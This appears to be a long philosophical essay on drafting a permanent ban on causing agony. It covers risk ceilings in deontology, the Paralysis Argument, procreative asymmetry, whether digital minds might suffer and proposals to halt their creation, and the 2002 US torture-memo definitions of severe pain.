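Huemer uses criminal courts to test the reply that the second shot becomes wrong after the first because it would take the total risk above the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 1 percent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.001 percent. Two million convictions would still punish about twenty innocent people, so a ceiling on the total risk would rule out any large justice system. If the ceiling applied instead to each juror's own verdicts, someone who had served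 before would need stronger evidence to convict than a newcomer on the same jury.

### Attempts to rescue absolute rules

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, apply the ceiling to each person separately. On their view, you may shoot both skiers, because the constraint protects individuals and two skiers together are not a third person with a further complaint. This view suits a ban on torture, which is meant to protect each victim from a terrible experience.

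However, a limit on each person's risk can permit a great many victims. In Huemer's example, the limit is 10 percent and a soldier can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, and kill a million innocent people. The limit forbids the shooting but permits destroying the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10 percent risk. Aboodi and colleagues treat the victims of a policy, such as people whom courts wrongly convict, as foreseen but unintended, but that defense isn't available under a ban that covers foreseen suffering.

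Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, asks more generally whether any absolute rule can handle risk. He requires that the rule permit some risky acts and forbid others, and that it judge the same conduct alike whether we count it as one act or many. If an agent must choose between two equally beneficial acts, the rule must permit only the less wrongful one. He proves that a rule can't meet these conditions if, like a fixed ceiling on risk, it judges each act by that act's own risks and ignores the alternatives.

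He also proves that two other kinds of rule can meet them. One requires agents to minimize expected wrongdoing and uses benefits only to break ties. It permits some risky acts, because sometimes every option is risky. But it would forbid a hugely beneficial act if another option were very slightly safer, so it is not much more practical than zero tolerance.

The other kind limits how much benefits can count when they come from wronging someone. Suppose that causing agony counts 100 against an act and that benefits can never count for more than 90. No benefit could then justify an act that was certain to cause agony, but a large enough one could justify an 89 percent risk of it. To rule out any risk above one in a million, drafters would have to hold that no benefit, however large, could count for more than a millionth as much as one person's agony. Lee-Stronach defends such limits by arguing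 that doing good is worth less, or nothing, when someone does it by wronging others. That is plausible for benefits gained through torture but harder to believe about a hospital that runs a small risk of causing agony.

Even if a ceiling can be defended, it is unclear where it should be. Tarsney derives one from stochastic dominance in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. An option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In his example, a man would like to go to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. The possible outcomes, from best to worst, are keeping a promise, going to the game without having promised to paint, painting without having promised to, and breaking a promise.

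If the chance that he promised is 50 percent, painting dominates, because he can't break a promise by painting and it is as likely as the game to turn out at least as well as an enjoyable game. At 49 percent painting no longer dominates, because the game has a 51 percent chance of turning out at least that well. So in simple cases it is irrational to run a risk of 50 percent or more of breaking an absolute rule.

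Fifty percent is far too high for torture, and Tarsney offers it only as a minimum that stricter principles could add to. The simple argument also assumes that obeying the rule is supremely valuable. That may be true of keeping a promise, but someone who goes for a walk without torturing anyone has done nothing remarkable. If obeying the ban is merely normal, the safe option doesn't dominate unless the other option is certain to break the ban. Tarsney says that enough uncertainty about the value of an agent's options would remove the need for this assumption and could bring the ceiling close to zero. But the ceiling would then depend on each agent's uncertainty, making it a poor basis for a law.

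Tarsney also describes a series of cases that challenges any absolute rule that allows some risk above zero. In the first, someone takes a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. If that is permissible, it seems permissible for a thousand people to do the same separately, for one person to do it a thousand times, and for that person to do it all by pressing one button. Pressing that button has a 99.996 percent chance of killing at least one innocent person. This is only slightly different from pressing a button that is certain to kill exactly ten innocent people and save ten thousand. An absolutist has to object somewhere in the series, and Tarsney finds serious drawbacks to objecting at any point.

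If a ban on foreseen agony permits acts with up to a set probability above zero of causing it, the ban is an absolute limit on risk, but it can't also guarantee that nobody will knowingly cause agony.

### The Paralysis Argument

In the cases so far, each act carried only a small risk. But MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out in *The Paralysis Argument* that almost any act is practically certain to harm somebody eventually. They argue that people who accept ordinary moral constraints against harming should therefore do as little as possible.

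- **Doing and allowing:** Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it.
- **Harms and benefits:** Reasons against harming some people are stronger than reasons to benefit others by the same amount.
- **Distant effects:** Almost anything a person does will eventually harm and benefit many people in ways nobody can foresee.
- **Responsibility:** The agent does these distant harms, and doesn't merely allow them.
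- **Balance:** The agent has no reason to expect the distant benefits to be greater than the distant harms.
- **Importance:** The distant effects matter far more in total than the effects the agent can foresee.

The premise about distant effects rests on how easily people's actions change who is born. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, and so who is born. That child will affect other people, including their chances of having children. Eventually, someone will die in a crash that would not otherwise have happened, and someone else will escape one.

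MacAskill and Mogensen compare driving to the supermarket to shaking a sealed box that contains a pair of enchanted dice, the Dice of Fortuna. If you shake the box, you get a dollar. A total below the average also saves somebody's life, and any other total kills somebody. Most people who accept constraints against harming would say that you shouldn't shake the box, because the chance of saving one person doesn't make up for the chance of killing another. Driving to the supermarket seems to be the same gamble, except that you get groceries instead of a dollar.

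Such harms can count even though they are remote. If a button on a conjuror's box started a machine with millions of hidden parts that would somehow kill a person in the front row, anyone who pressed the button would be killing that person, however complicated the machine was. People can also be responsible for harm that passes through other people's choices. Someone who sells weapons to a murderous dictator, for example, shares responsibility for the murders.

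MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is for people to work to improve the very long-term future, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected benefits of such work could be large enough to outweigh its distant harms. People would have to devote practically their whole lives to it, which MacAskill and Mogensen accept is extremely demanding.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that making a long future more likely also makes astronomical suffering more likely. If harms count for much more than benefits, working to secure a long future might be among the worst things a person could do. This objection is even more serious for an absolute ban on causing agony, because no benefit could make up for the agony.

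### Acts that raise nobody's risk

Unruh (2020) gives a better reply in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*. She agrees that distant harms are foreseeable in one sense, since a driver can know that somebody will be hurt without knowing who. But she argues that the constraint against doing harm gives no reason against an act if, judged at the time of acting, it doesn't increase anyone's risk.

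Suppose Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is likely to fall. She increases the risk to the drivers below. If a rock is already there and she swaps it for an identical one, a different driver may be hit, but she hasn't made the road more dangerous for anyone. Everyday acts are like the swap. They change who will suffer in the distant future, but driving to the supermarket gives no particular person more reason for fear than staying at home would.

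MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar reply. They imagine a town that buys an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a greater number of patients. They think the purchase is wrong, even though it improves everyone's chances of survival. This is a good objection to the idea that people may do any harm that leaves everyone safer overall. It is less convincing against Unruh, because the ambulance creates a specific new danger for pedestrians, while nobody can name a danger that the supermarket trip makes worse.

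The forum post gives a similar example. If you cut off a driver on his way to rob a bank, the robbery happens a few minutes later and goes differently, but you haven't harmed its victims.

A ban could adopt Unruh's idea by covering only acts that increase some being's chance of agony. Ordinary life would then be legal, but the interrogator and the prison officials would still break the ban. Whether the settlement would break it is less clear, because the settlers wouldn't otherwise exist and so have no earlier level of risk to compare against. The answer depends on whether creating them can wrong them.

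### Which scopes the argument threatens

The Paralysis Argument is a problem for bans that cover foreseen suffering, because they could forbid most acts. Limiting the ban to extreme suffering hardly helps, because the distant effects of most acts will include extreme suffering as well as mild. If the ban also covers suffering that people allow to happen, doing nothing would break it too.

Limiting the ban to intended suffering seems to avoid the argument, a suggestion that the blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits to David O'Brien. Someone driving to the supermarket doesn't aim at any distant deaths or use them as a means, so a constraint against intended harm permits the trip. The post adds that foreseen harms could still make an act wrong if they outweighed its benefits. That fits the two-level approach suggested earlier, which would ban intended agony outright and require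 a justification for foreseen agony.

*Chaos and Constraints* (Nye 2014), which gives an earlier version of the Paralysis Argument, objects to escaping the argument by forbidding only intended harm. Imagine that you can save five patients either by taking a healthy person's organs or by driving over four people trapped on the road to the hospital. If only intended harm is forbidden, you must drive over the four. Nye finds it absurd to kill three more people just to avoid a bad intention. He is right that this would be a terrible moral theory, but a permanent ban doesn't have to be a complete moral theory. It could forbid taking the organs while ordinary law forbade driving over the four.

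Huemer argues that intentional acts can also involve uncertainty about the victim. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy could say that he didn't care whether the people he killed were innocent. To condemn him, a rule against intentionally harming innocent people must specify a minimum probability that his victims are innocent.

A ban on intended suffering would face a similar question about digital minds. Suppose a company sells a game whose characters scream when players hurt them, and it thinks there is a 2 percent chance that they can feel. The company wants the screams but does not need the characters to suffer, so it could deny intending any suffering. Drafters could rule out this defence by forbidding people to deliberately subject a being to what would be torture if it could feel, unless the chance that it can feel is extremely low. They would still need to set a probability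 threshold, but even a strict one would restrict people little because it would apply only to one unusual kind of conduct.

### Ceilings, budgets and precautions

A ban on foreseen agony still needs a general rule about how probable the agony must be. The table applies several possible rules to the settlement, where each of a billion lives has a one in a thousand chance of including an hour of agony. It assumes that creating a life counts as causing the pain in it. The limits used in the rules are only illustrations.

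| Rule | The settlement as planned | What would make it legal |
|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling of one in a million on founding the settlement** | Forbidden, because some agony is practically certain | Reducing each settler's risk to about one in a million billion |
| **Ceiling of one in a million on creating each life** | Forbidden | Reducing each settler's risk a thousandfold, which would still leave about 1,000 victims |
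| **Budget of 1,000 expected hours of agony for the project** | Forbidden | Reducing the risk a thousandfold, or creating only a million settlers |
| **Duty to reduce risk as far as practicable** | Forbidden until the founders take precautions | Taking every practicable precaution, however many victims remain |

A limit on the probability of suffering from each act is the easiest rule to state, but what it permits depends on what counts as one act. The rule also ignores the number of victims. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine someone who is about to press a button because its chance of killing one person is just below the limit. She then learns that it has the same chance of killing a million people. Clearly she should reconsider, but a limit on probability alone would permit her to press the button in either case.

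A budget avoids both problems by limiting the expected amount of agony from a whole policy. Founders would gain nothing by describing the settlement as a billion small acts, and doubling the number of settlers would require halving the risk to each. Tarsney finds it implausible that a person may not take a risk open to someone else merely because she has used up her "moral risk budget". This objection is stronger against budgets for individuals than against those for governments and companies, which already work under shared limits on pollution.

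A budget is harder to set for a permanent ban. Any fixed total would eventually run out, and if the first generation of settlers used all 1,000 hours, nobody could legally create a second generation. A budget that renewed with each generation would avoid this, but it would permit some agony forever.

A duty to reduce risk as far as practicable would become stricter as medicine improved. If better pain relief cut each settler's risk to one in a hundred thousand, the founders would have to provide it, but about 10,000 settlers would still suffer. Drafters would need to say whether abandoning the project counts as a practicable precaution. If it does, the duty forbids the settlement and comes close to Lee-Stronach's rule of minimizing wrongdoing first. If it doesn't, the duty permits projects with any number of victims, and later rulers could decide that very few precautions were practicable.

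Unruh's work suggests that one way to judge which risks people should have to give up is by how much they would lose. She extends Woollard's argument about bodies and belongings to risk, since people who could never risk harming anyone couldn't cook or drive. Someone who drops stones from a balcony for fun can't make the same complaint, because they would lose very little by stopping. On this approach, the founders' case would depend partly on how much they would lose by waiting until they could make the settlement safer.

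The most workable rule for foreseen agony would probably combine a renewable budget for each large project with a duty to go below it where practicable. It would also need a limit on each individual's risk, because a budget alone would let planners concentrate all the danger on a few people. Nobody has a principled reason to choose one in a million over one in ten million, so the first drafters could easily set the limits too high. They could reduce the damage by allowing later generations to lower the limits but never raise them. But a limit that was too strict would then be permanent, so the drafters would have to start with one people could certainly live with.

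## Creating beings whose good lives include pain

A limit on risk restrains the founders of the settlement only if creating people counts as causing the pain in their lives. In some cases it clearly does. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a button that creates a man called Zeke, who suffers for sixty years and has no happiness. Whoever pressed it could hardly deny responsibility for his suffering. A ban that exempted such cases would also be easy to evade, because an owner who couldn't legally put a digital mind into agony could delete it and start another that was in agony from its first moment.

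In other cases the creator seems much less responsible. If a woman of seventy slips on ice and breaks her hip, nobody would say that her parents inflicted the pain, even though she wouldn't have felt it if she had never been born. Her parents had no control over the ice, whereas Zeke's maker decided everything about his life. Chicken breeders fall in between, because lameness results partly from the fast growth they select for. A ban on foreseen suffering might therefore hold creators responsible only for pain that results from a being's design or from conditions they control.

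Parents know that any child they have will get hungry, cut teeth and catch fevers, even though they don't design the human body. A ban on all foreseen suffering would therefore prohibit having children unless it exempted such pain or allowed the good things in a child's life to justify it.

### The procreative asymmetry

Pummer contrasts Zeke with Eve, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. Many people think it would be wrong to create Zeke but not wrong to leave Eve uncreated. These judgments reflect the procreative asymmetry, the view that expected misery is a reason against creating a being, while expected happiness is a weaker reason for creating it, or no reason at all. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits the philosopher Jan Narveson with first formulating this view, in 1967.

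Narveson thought that morality is about making people happy, not creating happy people. On this person-affecting view, an act is wrong only if it is bad for someone in particular. Someone you create can therefore have a complaint against you, but if you decide not to create someone, nobody has missed out.

In *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry*, Frick (2020) proposes that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existence. In *Making people happy, not making happy people*, Frick (2014) compares this with promising. You have a reason to keep any promise you make, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. In the same way, you can meet the requirement "if I create someone, her life goes well" by creating nobody, but you violate it if you create someone whose life doesn't go well.

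Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's theory more plausible than earlier accounts but dispute how well it works. Aaron (2022) rejects the argument that if we should help people for their own sake, we can have no reason to create happy people. After all, someone might create Eve for her sake, if living would be good for her.

*A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige 1998) offers a third explanation, that a satisfied preference is no better than no preference at all. In the paper's example, someone gives Kate a pill that makes her want the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House to be red, then paints the tree red. Kate has what she wants, but it is hard to see what good this has done. If all happiness is like that, creating Eve adds nothing of value, while creating Zeke makes the world worse because his wants are frustrated. The example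 is less convincing for pleasures that people enjoy without first wanting them.

Some philosophers doubt the asymmetry. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, argues that it presupposes an ad hoc claim about how the good and bad states in a life have value. Chappell, in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, thinks people have no duty to procreate because such a duty would be too demanding. Pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than giving up a kidney. On his view, a possible child's happiness can still be a reason to create the child, even though parents may decline. Creating digital minds requires no pregnancy, so the reason to create happy ones might be harder to set aside, and a permanent ban on creating them could be a large moral loss.

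### What offsets the pain in a good life

The asymmetry is a problem for anyone who thinks parenthood is permissible. Suppose Amy would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. If her suffering counts against creating her and her happiness has no weight, it is wrong to create her. By the same reasoning, it is wrong to create anyone who will ever feel pain, even from a stubbed toe.

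McMahan (2013) avoids this by looking at the life as a whole. Causing someone to exist harms them only if the good in their life doesn't compensate for the bad, so Amy's happiness can cancel her suffering without being a reason to create her. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain why happiness can cancel suffering but is not itself a reason to create someone, which is close to McMahan's own complaint about the asymmetry.

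Pummer's explanation relies on two kinds of moral reason. A requiring reason makes it wrong not to do something, unless other reasons oppose it. A permitting reason can make an act permissible but never obligatory. If you can stop a boulder from killing a stranger only by putting your legs in its path, the stranger's life gives you a requiring reason to help, and the loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason not to, so you may do either. Similarly, Amy's six months of suffering give you a requiring reason not to create her, and her sixty years of happiness give you a permitting reason to create her.

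This explains why people are permitted, but not required, to have children. It doesn't establish how much good in a life would justify a given amount of suffering. Pummer invites readers to change the numbers if they think Amy's sixty years are too few, but a lawmaker would have to set fixed numbers.

Pummer also asks whether one being's happiness can justify another's suffering. He thinks many people would find it wrong to create Albert, who has sixty happy years, if this also created Zara, whose whole life is six months of suffering. But he would accept one slightly miserable life for the sake of billions of very happy ones on a distant planet. More tentatively, he would accept Zeke's sixty years of suffering for the sake of those billions, but not for people who are only just happy, however many there were. He believes a life's own happiness does more to justify its suffering than other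 people's happiness does.

The settlement is therefore fairly good on his view. If the settlers live for eighty years, a victim's hour of unbearable pain is about one 700,000th of her own good life. That fraction will not matter to someone who thinks that no amount of happiness offsets extreme suffering.

### Benatar's argument

The South African philosopher David Benatar accepts the conclusion that Pummer avoids. He argues that coming into existence is always a harm, however good the life. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, restates his premises:

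- **Pain present:** The presence of pain is bad.
- **Pleasure present:** The presence of pleasure is good.
- **Pain absent:** The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy its absence.
- **Pleasure absent:** The absence of pleasure is not bad unless it deprives somebody.

Never existing has an advantage over a life that includes pain, because it avoids the pain. The life's pleasures are good for the person who has them, but they are not an advantage over never existing, because their absence would deprive nobody. It follows that never existing is better, however much pleasure the life contains. Even a life of bliss with one pinprick would be a harm to the person who lived it.

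Benatar argues that these premises best explain other common judgments. People think they have a duty not to create miserable children, but no duty to create happy ones. It is odd to have a child for the child's benefit, but not odd to avoid having one for the child's sake. Parents can regret creating a suffering child for that child's sake, but nobody can regret failing to create a happy child for the sake of that child, who never existed. People feel sad about distant suffering, but not about the absence of happy people on an empty island.

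In *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, Bradley (2010) objects that Benatar's argument contradicts the meaning of "better". If pleasure is good and its absence is not good, then pleasure is better than its absence. Benatar might answer that the pleasures missing when someone never exists have no value to compare, because they are not states of any person. But the same would be true of the missing pains, so never existing would lose its advantage.

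If Benatar dropped the word "better" and said only that pain is a reason against creating someone and pleasure is no reason in favor, he would just be stating the asymmetry. Someone could accept it and still have children by appealing to Pummer's permitting reasons. Benatar's case would then depend on whether his premises explain the four judgments better than other theories do.

Benatar considers a rival view from Rivka Weinberg, who says that we have obligations only to people who do or will exist. He replies that she applies this selectively. Refusing to create a happy person leaves nobody worse off, but refusing to create a miserable one leaves nobody better off, so by her reasoning we should have no duty to refuse. Pummer's view that an act is wrong because someone can complain of it supplies an answer. The duty depends on whether breaking it would leave a victim, and only the miserable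 person would be one. This also seems a more natural explanation than a benefit that nobody receives.

### Shiffrin's argument

In a 1999 paper, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagined a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a nearby island but can't ask their permission. He flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth five million dollars. One cube breaks a man's arm. The man keeps the gold and admits he is better off overall, yet he seems to have a fair complaint and a claim to compensation. He would not have the same complaint if a rescuer had broken his arm while pulling him, unconscious, out of danger.

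Shiffrin's argument about procreation runs roughly as follows.

- **Consent:** Harming someone without consent can be justified by saving them from a greater harm, but not merely by giving them a benefit.
- **Harm:** Everyone who comes into existence will suffer harms, some of them serious.
- **No rescue:** Creating people doesn't save them from anything, because never existing would not have harmed them.
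- **No consent:** Nobody can agree in advance to their own creation.

Having children therefore imposes harm on them without their consent for the sake of a benefit. Shiffrin concludes that this is morally more hazardous than people assume, but not that it is wrong. She also concludes that parents may owe their children something for the burdens of life.

Her principle about consent may be too strict. Parents make children practice the piano and take them skiing, which can involve tears and broken bones, for benefits the children could do without. Also, the rich man ignored an islander who already had a will of his own and a right to be left alone, but when parents decide to have a child, there is no child yet whose wishes they could ignore. Still, the child will later have to live with the decision, so being unable to ask her seems a poor reason to owe her nothing.

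The gold case is most useful for understanding avoidable harm. The islander's complaint would be much stronger if the rich man could have landed the plane and handed out the gold, but few parents have such an alternative.

### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem arises because many choices affect who will exist as well as how well they live. Suppose that continuing high carbon emissions would make life much worse, though still worth living, for the people alive in two hundred years. Cutting emissions would change when people met and conceived children, so eventually none of the same people would exist. Those who lived in the hotter world could not say that high emissions had made them worse off, because they would never have lived otherwise. Yet it seems wrong to leave them that world.

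A ban on suffering would have the same problem if it defined harm as leaving someone worse off. Imagine a company that can build either of two digital minds, which would be equally happy except that one would also spend six months in misery. If the company builds that one, the mind can't claim that it would have been better off under the other design, because that design would have produced a different mind. By that definition, the company would have harmed nobody unless the mind's life was not worth living.

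The remedy is to count the suffering itself, without asking what would have happened to the victim otherwise. On Pummer's view, Amy can be glad to exist and still have a complaint about her six months of suffering. Her happiness makes it permissible to create her if the alternative is to create nobody, but not if the alternative is to create Bobby, because he would be just as happy and suffer less. The table gives Pummer's verdicts for the choice between Amy, Bobby and nobody.

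| Amy's life | Bobby's life | May you create Amy? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years happy, 6 months suffering | 60 years happy, no suffering | No |
| 60 years happy, 6 months suffering | 60 years happy, 1 month suffering | No |
| 60 years happy, 6 months suffering | 40 years happy, 1 month suffering | Perhaps, if 20 more happy years justify 5 more months of suffering |
| 40 years happy, no suffering | 60 years happy, no suffering | Yes |

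Many people reject the last verdict because Amy's life is clearly the worse one. *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (Aaron 2023) offers a single explanation of the asymmetry and of why it is wrong to create the worse-off person. According to Pummer, this explanation depends on the idea that a life can give grounds for complaint by falling short of some standard, even without suffering. In reply, Pummer imagines that opening your fridge would create Amy as an adult somewhere remote, where she would live for one contented day and die peacefully. He thinks it would still be permissible to open the fridge for your slice of watermelon. Drafters of a ban on suffering don't have to settle this dispute, since neither life in the last row contains suffering.

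### Four clauses

A permanent ban could deal with creation in at least four ways. The table applies each clause to ordinary parents and to the settlement.

| Clause | Ordinary parenthood | The settlement |
|---|---|---|
| **Create no being that will suffer at all** | Forbidden | Forbidden, even without the hours of agony, if settlers ever feel ordinary pain |
| **Create no being that will suffer extremely** | Depends on how much risk the ban allows | Forbidden as planned |
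| **Create no being whose life will not be worth living** | Allowed unless the parents can foresee a miserable life | Allowed |
| **Create beings only if relief and exit are guaranteed** | Forbidden if the guarantee is strict | Forbidden until the founders can stop the pain promptly |

A clause against any suffering would end the human species unless technology first made lives like Eve's possible. Benatar might welcome extinction, but hardly anyone else would support the ban. A clause against only extreme suffering could also rule out having children, because burns, cancer and cluster headaches are common enough that no parent can be sure a child will avoid them. To allow parenthood, the clause would have to tolerate a fairly high risk for each child. The founders could then argue that their settlers face no more risk than ordinary children do.

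The clause about lives worth living is the easiest for parents to obey, but it would allow someone to create a being that endured a year of torture, provided that enough joyful centuries followed. It would also allow a company to build a mind that suffers when it could have built one that doesn't. And if only the being's total happiness counts, a maker could make more suffering permissible by adding more pleasure.

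Guaranteeing relief and exit comes closest to answering Shiffrin's worry, because the creator accepts an obligation to the being along with the power to create it. Relief would mean treatment that ends severe pain quickly, and exit would mean that the being can leave a situation, or its life, if it no longer wants to continue. This would focus the settlement's founders on stopping pain quickly, which matters most, since a victim whose pain stopped after ten seconds would be spared more than 99 percent of the hour.

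No human parent could honestly give such a guarantee. Babies can't ask to leave, and many hospitals lack strong painkillers, so a strict version of the clause would forbid people in poor countries from having children. Enforcing any of these clauses against parents would also require the state to control pregnancy, which would be as intrusive as the duty to procreate that Chappell finds too demanding. There is a good case for leaving human reproduction to ordinary law and applying the permanent clauses only to beings that somebody designs.

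Even a designed being might never use its exit, however bad its life was. Metzinger (2021) argues in *Artificial Suffering* that evolution gave humans an "existence bias", which makes them almost always choose to go on living, even when it isn't in their own interest. A designed being could have the same bias, and its maker could install it on purpose. Exit can therefore supplement a duty to provide relief but can't replace it.

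### When the maker chooses whether a being can suffer

Parents can say that pain comes with the only kind of body they know how to make. The makers of digital minds may not have this excuse. If they can choose between a mind that suffers and an equally happy one that doesn't, they face the choice between Amy and Bobby each time they create one.

Metzinger considers four conditions necessary for suffering. The being must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a bad state as its own. It must have states with negative value, which it wants to end. And those states must be "transparent", meaning that it can't experience them as mere representations and so can't distance itself from them. If he is right, blocking any one of the four would prevent suffering. For example, a system might register a failure to meet its goals the way a pilot reads a warning light.

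Engineers couldn't yet rely on this list. There is no agreed theory of consciousness, and if any of the conditions turned out to be unnecessary for suffering, a system designed to block it could pass inspection and still be in agony. Blocking a condition may also make a system less efficient. Metzinger cites work suggesting that a mind aware of its own states as representations would need more computation. He expects suffering to become commercially attractive if it makes AI systems learn faster, because a system that can't switch off its distress has a constant motive to improve.

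That motive is a reason for the ban to put the burden of proof on the maker. A company claiming that its system needs to suffer would have to show that no painless design could do the work, and even then faster learning looks like a weak justification. Richer goods, such as love that makes grief possible, might justify more suffering. Pummer's case, in which twenty extra happy years come with five extra months of suffering, illustrates that the least painful life isn't always the best one to create.

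Several proposals already set a stricter standard for creating digital minds than anyone sets for parents. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that digital minds spend an overwhelming share of their time above the zero point between good and bad experience, and no time far below it. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that governments require that digital minds spend no time below zero. Bostrom and Shulman's version is more practical for a permanent rule because it allows for mild discomfort and for errors in measuring the zero point.

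### Proposals to halt the creation of digital minds

If makers can't tell whether a system suffers, they can't promise to build only happy ones. Metzinger therefore proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons, and that nobody can currently calculate the size of this risk. Meanwhile, he wants governments and scientists to study what suffering is. Depending on what they find, the ban could end early, continue beyond 2050 or be narrowed to certain kinds of experience.

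*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls this argument unsound and based on a category error. But Metzinger's premise is only that nobody knows whether machines will ever be conscious. To refute it, a critic would need good evidence that they won't be, which is hard to find without an agreed theory of consciousness.

The practical objections are more troubling. The forum post, which supports at least a temporary ban, concedes that careful laboratories might obey it while reckless ones carried on in secret. A researcher who suspected that a system was sentient might keep quiet to avoid punishment, leaving the system without help. Limiting the ban to those who act "knowingly" could also reward researchers for avoiding evidence that a system is sentient. Metzinger acknowledges that the research he recommends could produce the first artificial suffering, or teach malicious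 people how to cause it.

These drawbacks would matter more if the halt were permanent. In *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* (2026), the philosopher Bradford Saad argues that society should prevent the creation of digital minds for now but not forever. His reasons include public indifference to digital minds, ignorance about their interests and the lack of institutions to protect them. All of these could change, and an absolute ban would then need another justification, such as an argument like Benatar's applied to machines.

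Saad suggests four types of exit condition, which would trigger the end of the halt:

- **Lower risk:** The danger of large-scale digital suffering, among other catastrophes, has fallen far enough.
- **Technology:** Developers can, for example, reliably monitor the states that matter to a digital mind's welfare.
- **Knowledge:** Experts largely agree about which systems are digital minds and whether their lives would be good.
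- **Society:** Institutions exist to protect them, or a democratic majority supports another approach.

He doesn't choose among them, and says a condition is useless if nobody can state it concretely. He also recommends stricter conditions if the decision to proceed would be hard to reverse. A government that changed course could stop more minds from being created, but it would still have to look after those that already existed.

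Saad wants a way to revise the conditions for ending the halt as evidence improves, which conflicts with making them permanent. The simplest solution is to keep the halt in ordinary law and reserve the permanent ban for the treatment of any digital minds that exist, including a ban on deliberately creating one in agony. If a legislature then lifted the halt too early, it would expose new minds to mistakes, but it couldn't legalize torturing them.

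Ordinary law could also discourage creation without forbidding it. In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad considers taxing systems according to how many signs of moral status they show, and requiring a license for those that show many. To get a license, a developer might have to offer exit rights, interview systems about their welfare and preserve their weights. Preserving the weights could make exit less final for a digital mind than for a person. If a mind wanted to stop, someone could store it and restart it only when its life was likely to be better.

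## Loopholes at the edge of a threshold

If a ban applies only above a threshold of suffering, people know how much they may still cause. Suppose a digital mind works harder the more distress it feels, and a ban applies from 8 upward on a ten-point scale. Its owner faces no penalty at 3 or at 7.9, so he has an incentive to choose 7.9. That is an improvement if he would otherwise have chosen 10. But an owner who would have stopped at 5 out of caution may move up to 7.9 once he knows it is legal.

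Waldron (2004), in *Torture and Positive Law*, finds something unhealthy in the search for an exact definition of torture, because it can come from people who want "something to game, a determinate envelope to push". This worry is more serious for torture than for most offences, because hardly anyone has a good reason to hurt a prisoner almost as much as a torturer would, whereas a driver may have good reasons to drive just below the speed limit. The worry is less convincing for a ban that covers foreseen suffering, because the staff of a burn ward need to know how much pain their treatments are allowed to cause.

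### The organ-failure standard

In April 2002, after the arrest of a suspected al-Qaeda leader, the CIA asked the US Justice Department what the federal torture statute prohibited (Margolis, 2010, *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*). The department's Office of Legal Counsel replied with *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), the memorandum mentioned earlier for its narrow view of intent. The statute covers "severe" pain or suffering but, like the United Nations convention against torture, doesn't define "severe".

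The department's lawyers first consulted dictionaries, which suggested that "severe pain" means pain that is hard to endure. They then found the phrase in laws on health benefits, which define a medical emergency by acute symptoms, including severe pain, that a sensible person would expect to lead to serious harm, such as organ failure, without immediate treatment. The lawyers concluded that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure or even death.

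That conclusion doesn't follow. The health laws count severe pain as a sign that something may be badly wrong, so a patient with terrible stomach pain can qualify even if doctors find nothing dangerous. The laws contain no estimate of how much organ failure hurts, and failing kidneys may hurt very little.

The lawyers also relied on international rulings that certain methods fell short of torture. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled that five methods used by British forces in Northern Ireland, including hooding and sleep deprivation, were inhuman or degrading but not torture. The Office of Legal Counsel treated such rulings as evidence that many similar methods stay below the threshold. Rulings that condemned these methods therefore helped interrogators argue that a ban on torture alone permitted them.

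The convention's weaker rules on lesser cruelty had a similar effect. States must make torture a crime but needn't do the same for other cruel treatment, so the lawyers inferred that "torture" must mean only the most extreme acts. Drafters who back up a permanent ban with a weaker one for lesser suffering could give later judges the same excuse to raise the permanent ban's threshold.

The department withdrew the memorandum in June 2004, after newspapers reported on it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004) rejected the organ-failure standard and held that pain can be severe without being excruciating. It also accepted that physical suffering can be torture without severe pain, but only if the suffering lasts for some time.

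The new opinion kept the statute's closed list of causes for mental suffering. The harm must be prolonged and must result from severe physical pain or the threat of it, mind-altering drugs or similar procedures, a threat of imminent death, or such threats against someone else. Sustained humiliation is not on the list, so an interrogator who drove a prisoner to lasting despair through humiliation alone could argue that the statute didn't apply.

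Lowering the threshold for physical pain changed less than one might expect. In a footnote, the Office of Legal Counsel said it had reviewed its own earlier opinions on detainees and did not believe any of their conclusions would be different under the lower threshold. The methods might have been well below both thresholds, but the lawyers acknowledged that nobody can measure pain objectively, so they had no reliable way to check.

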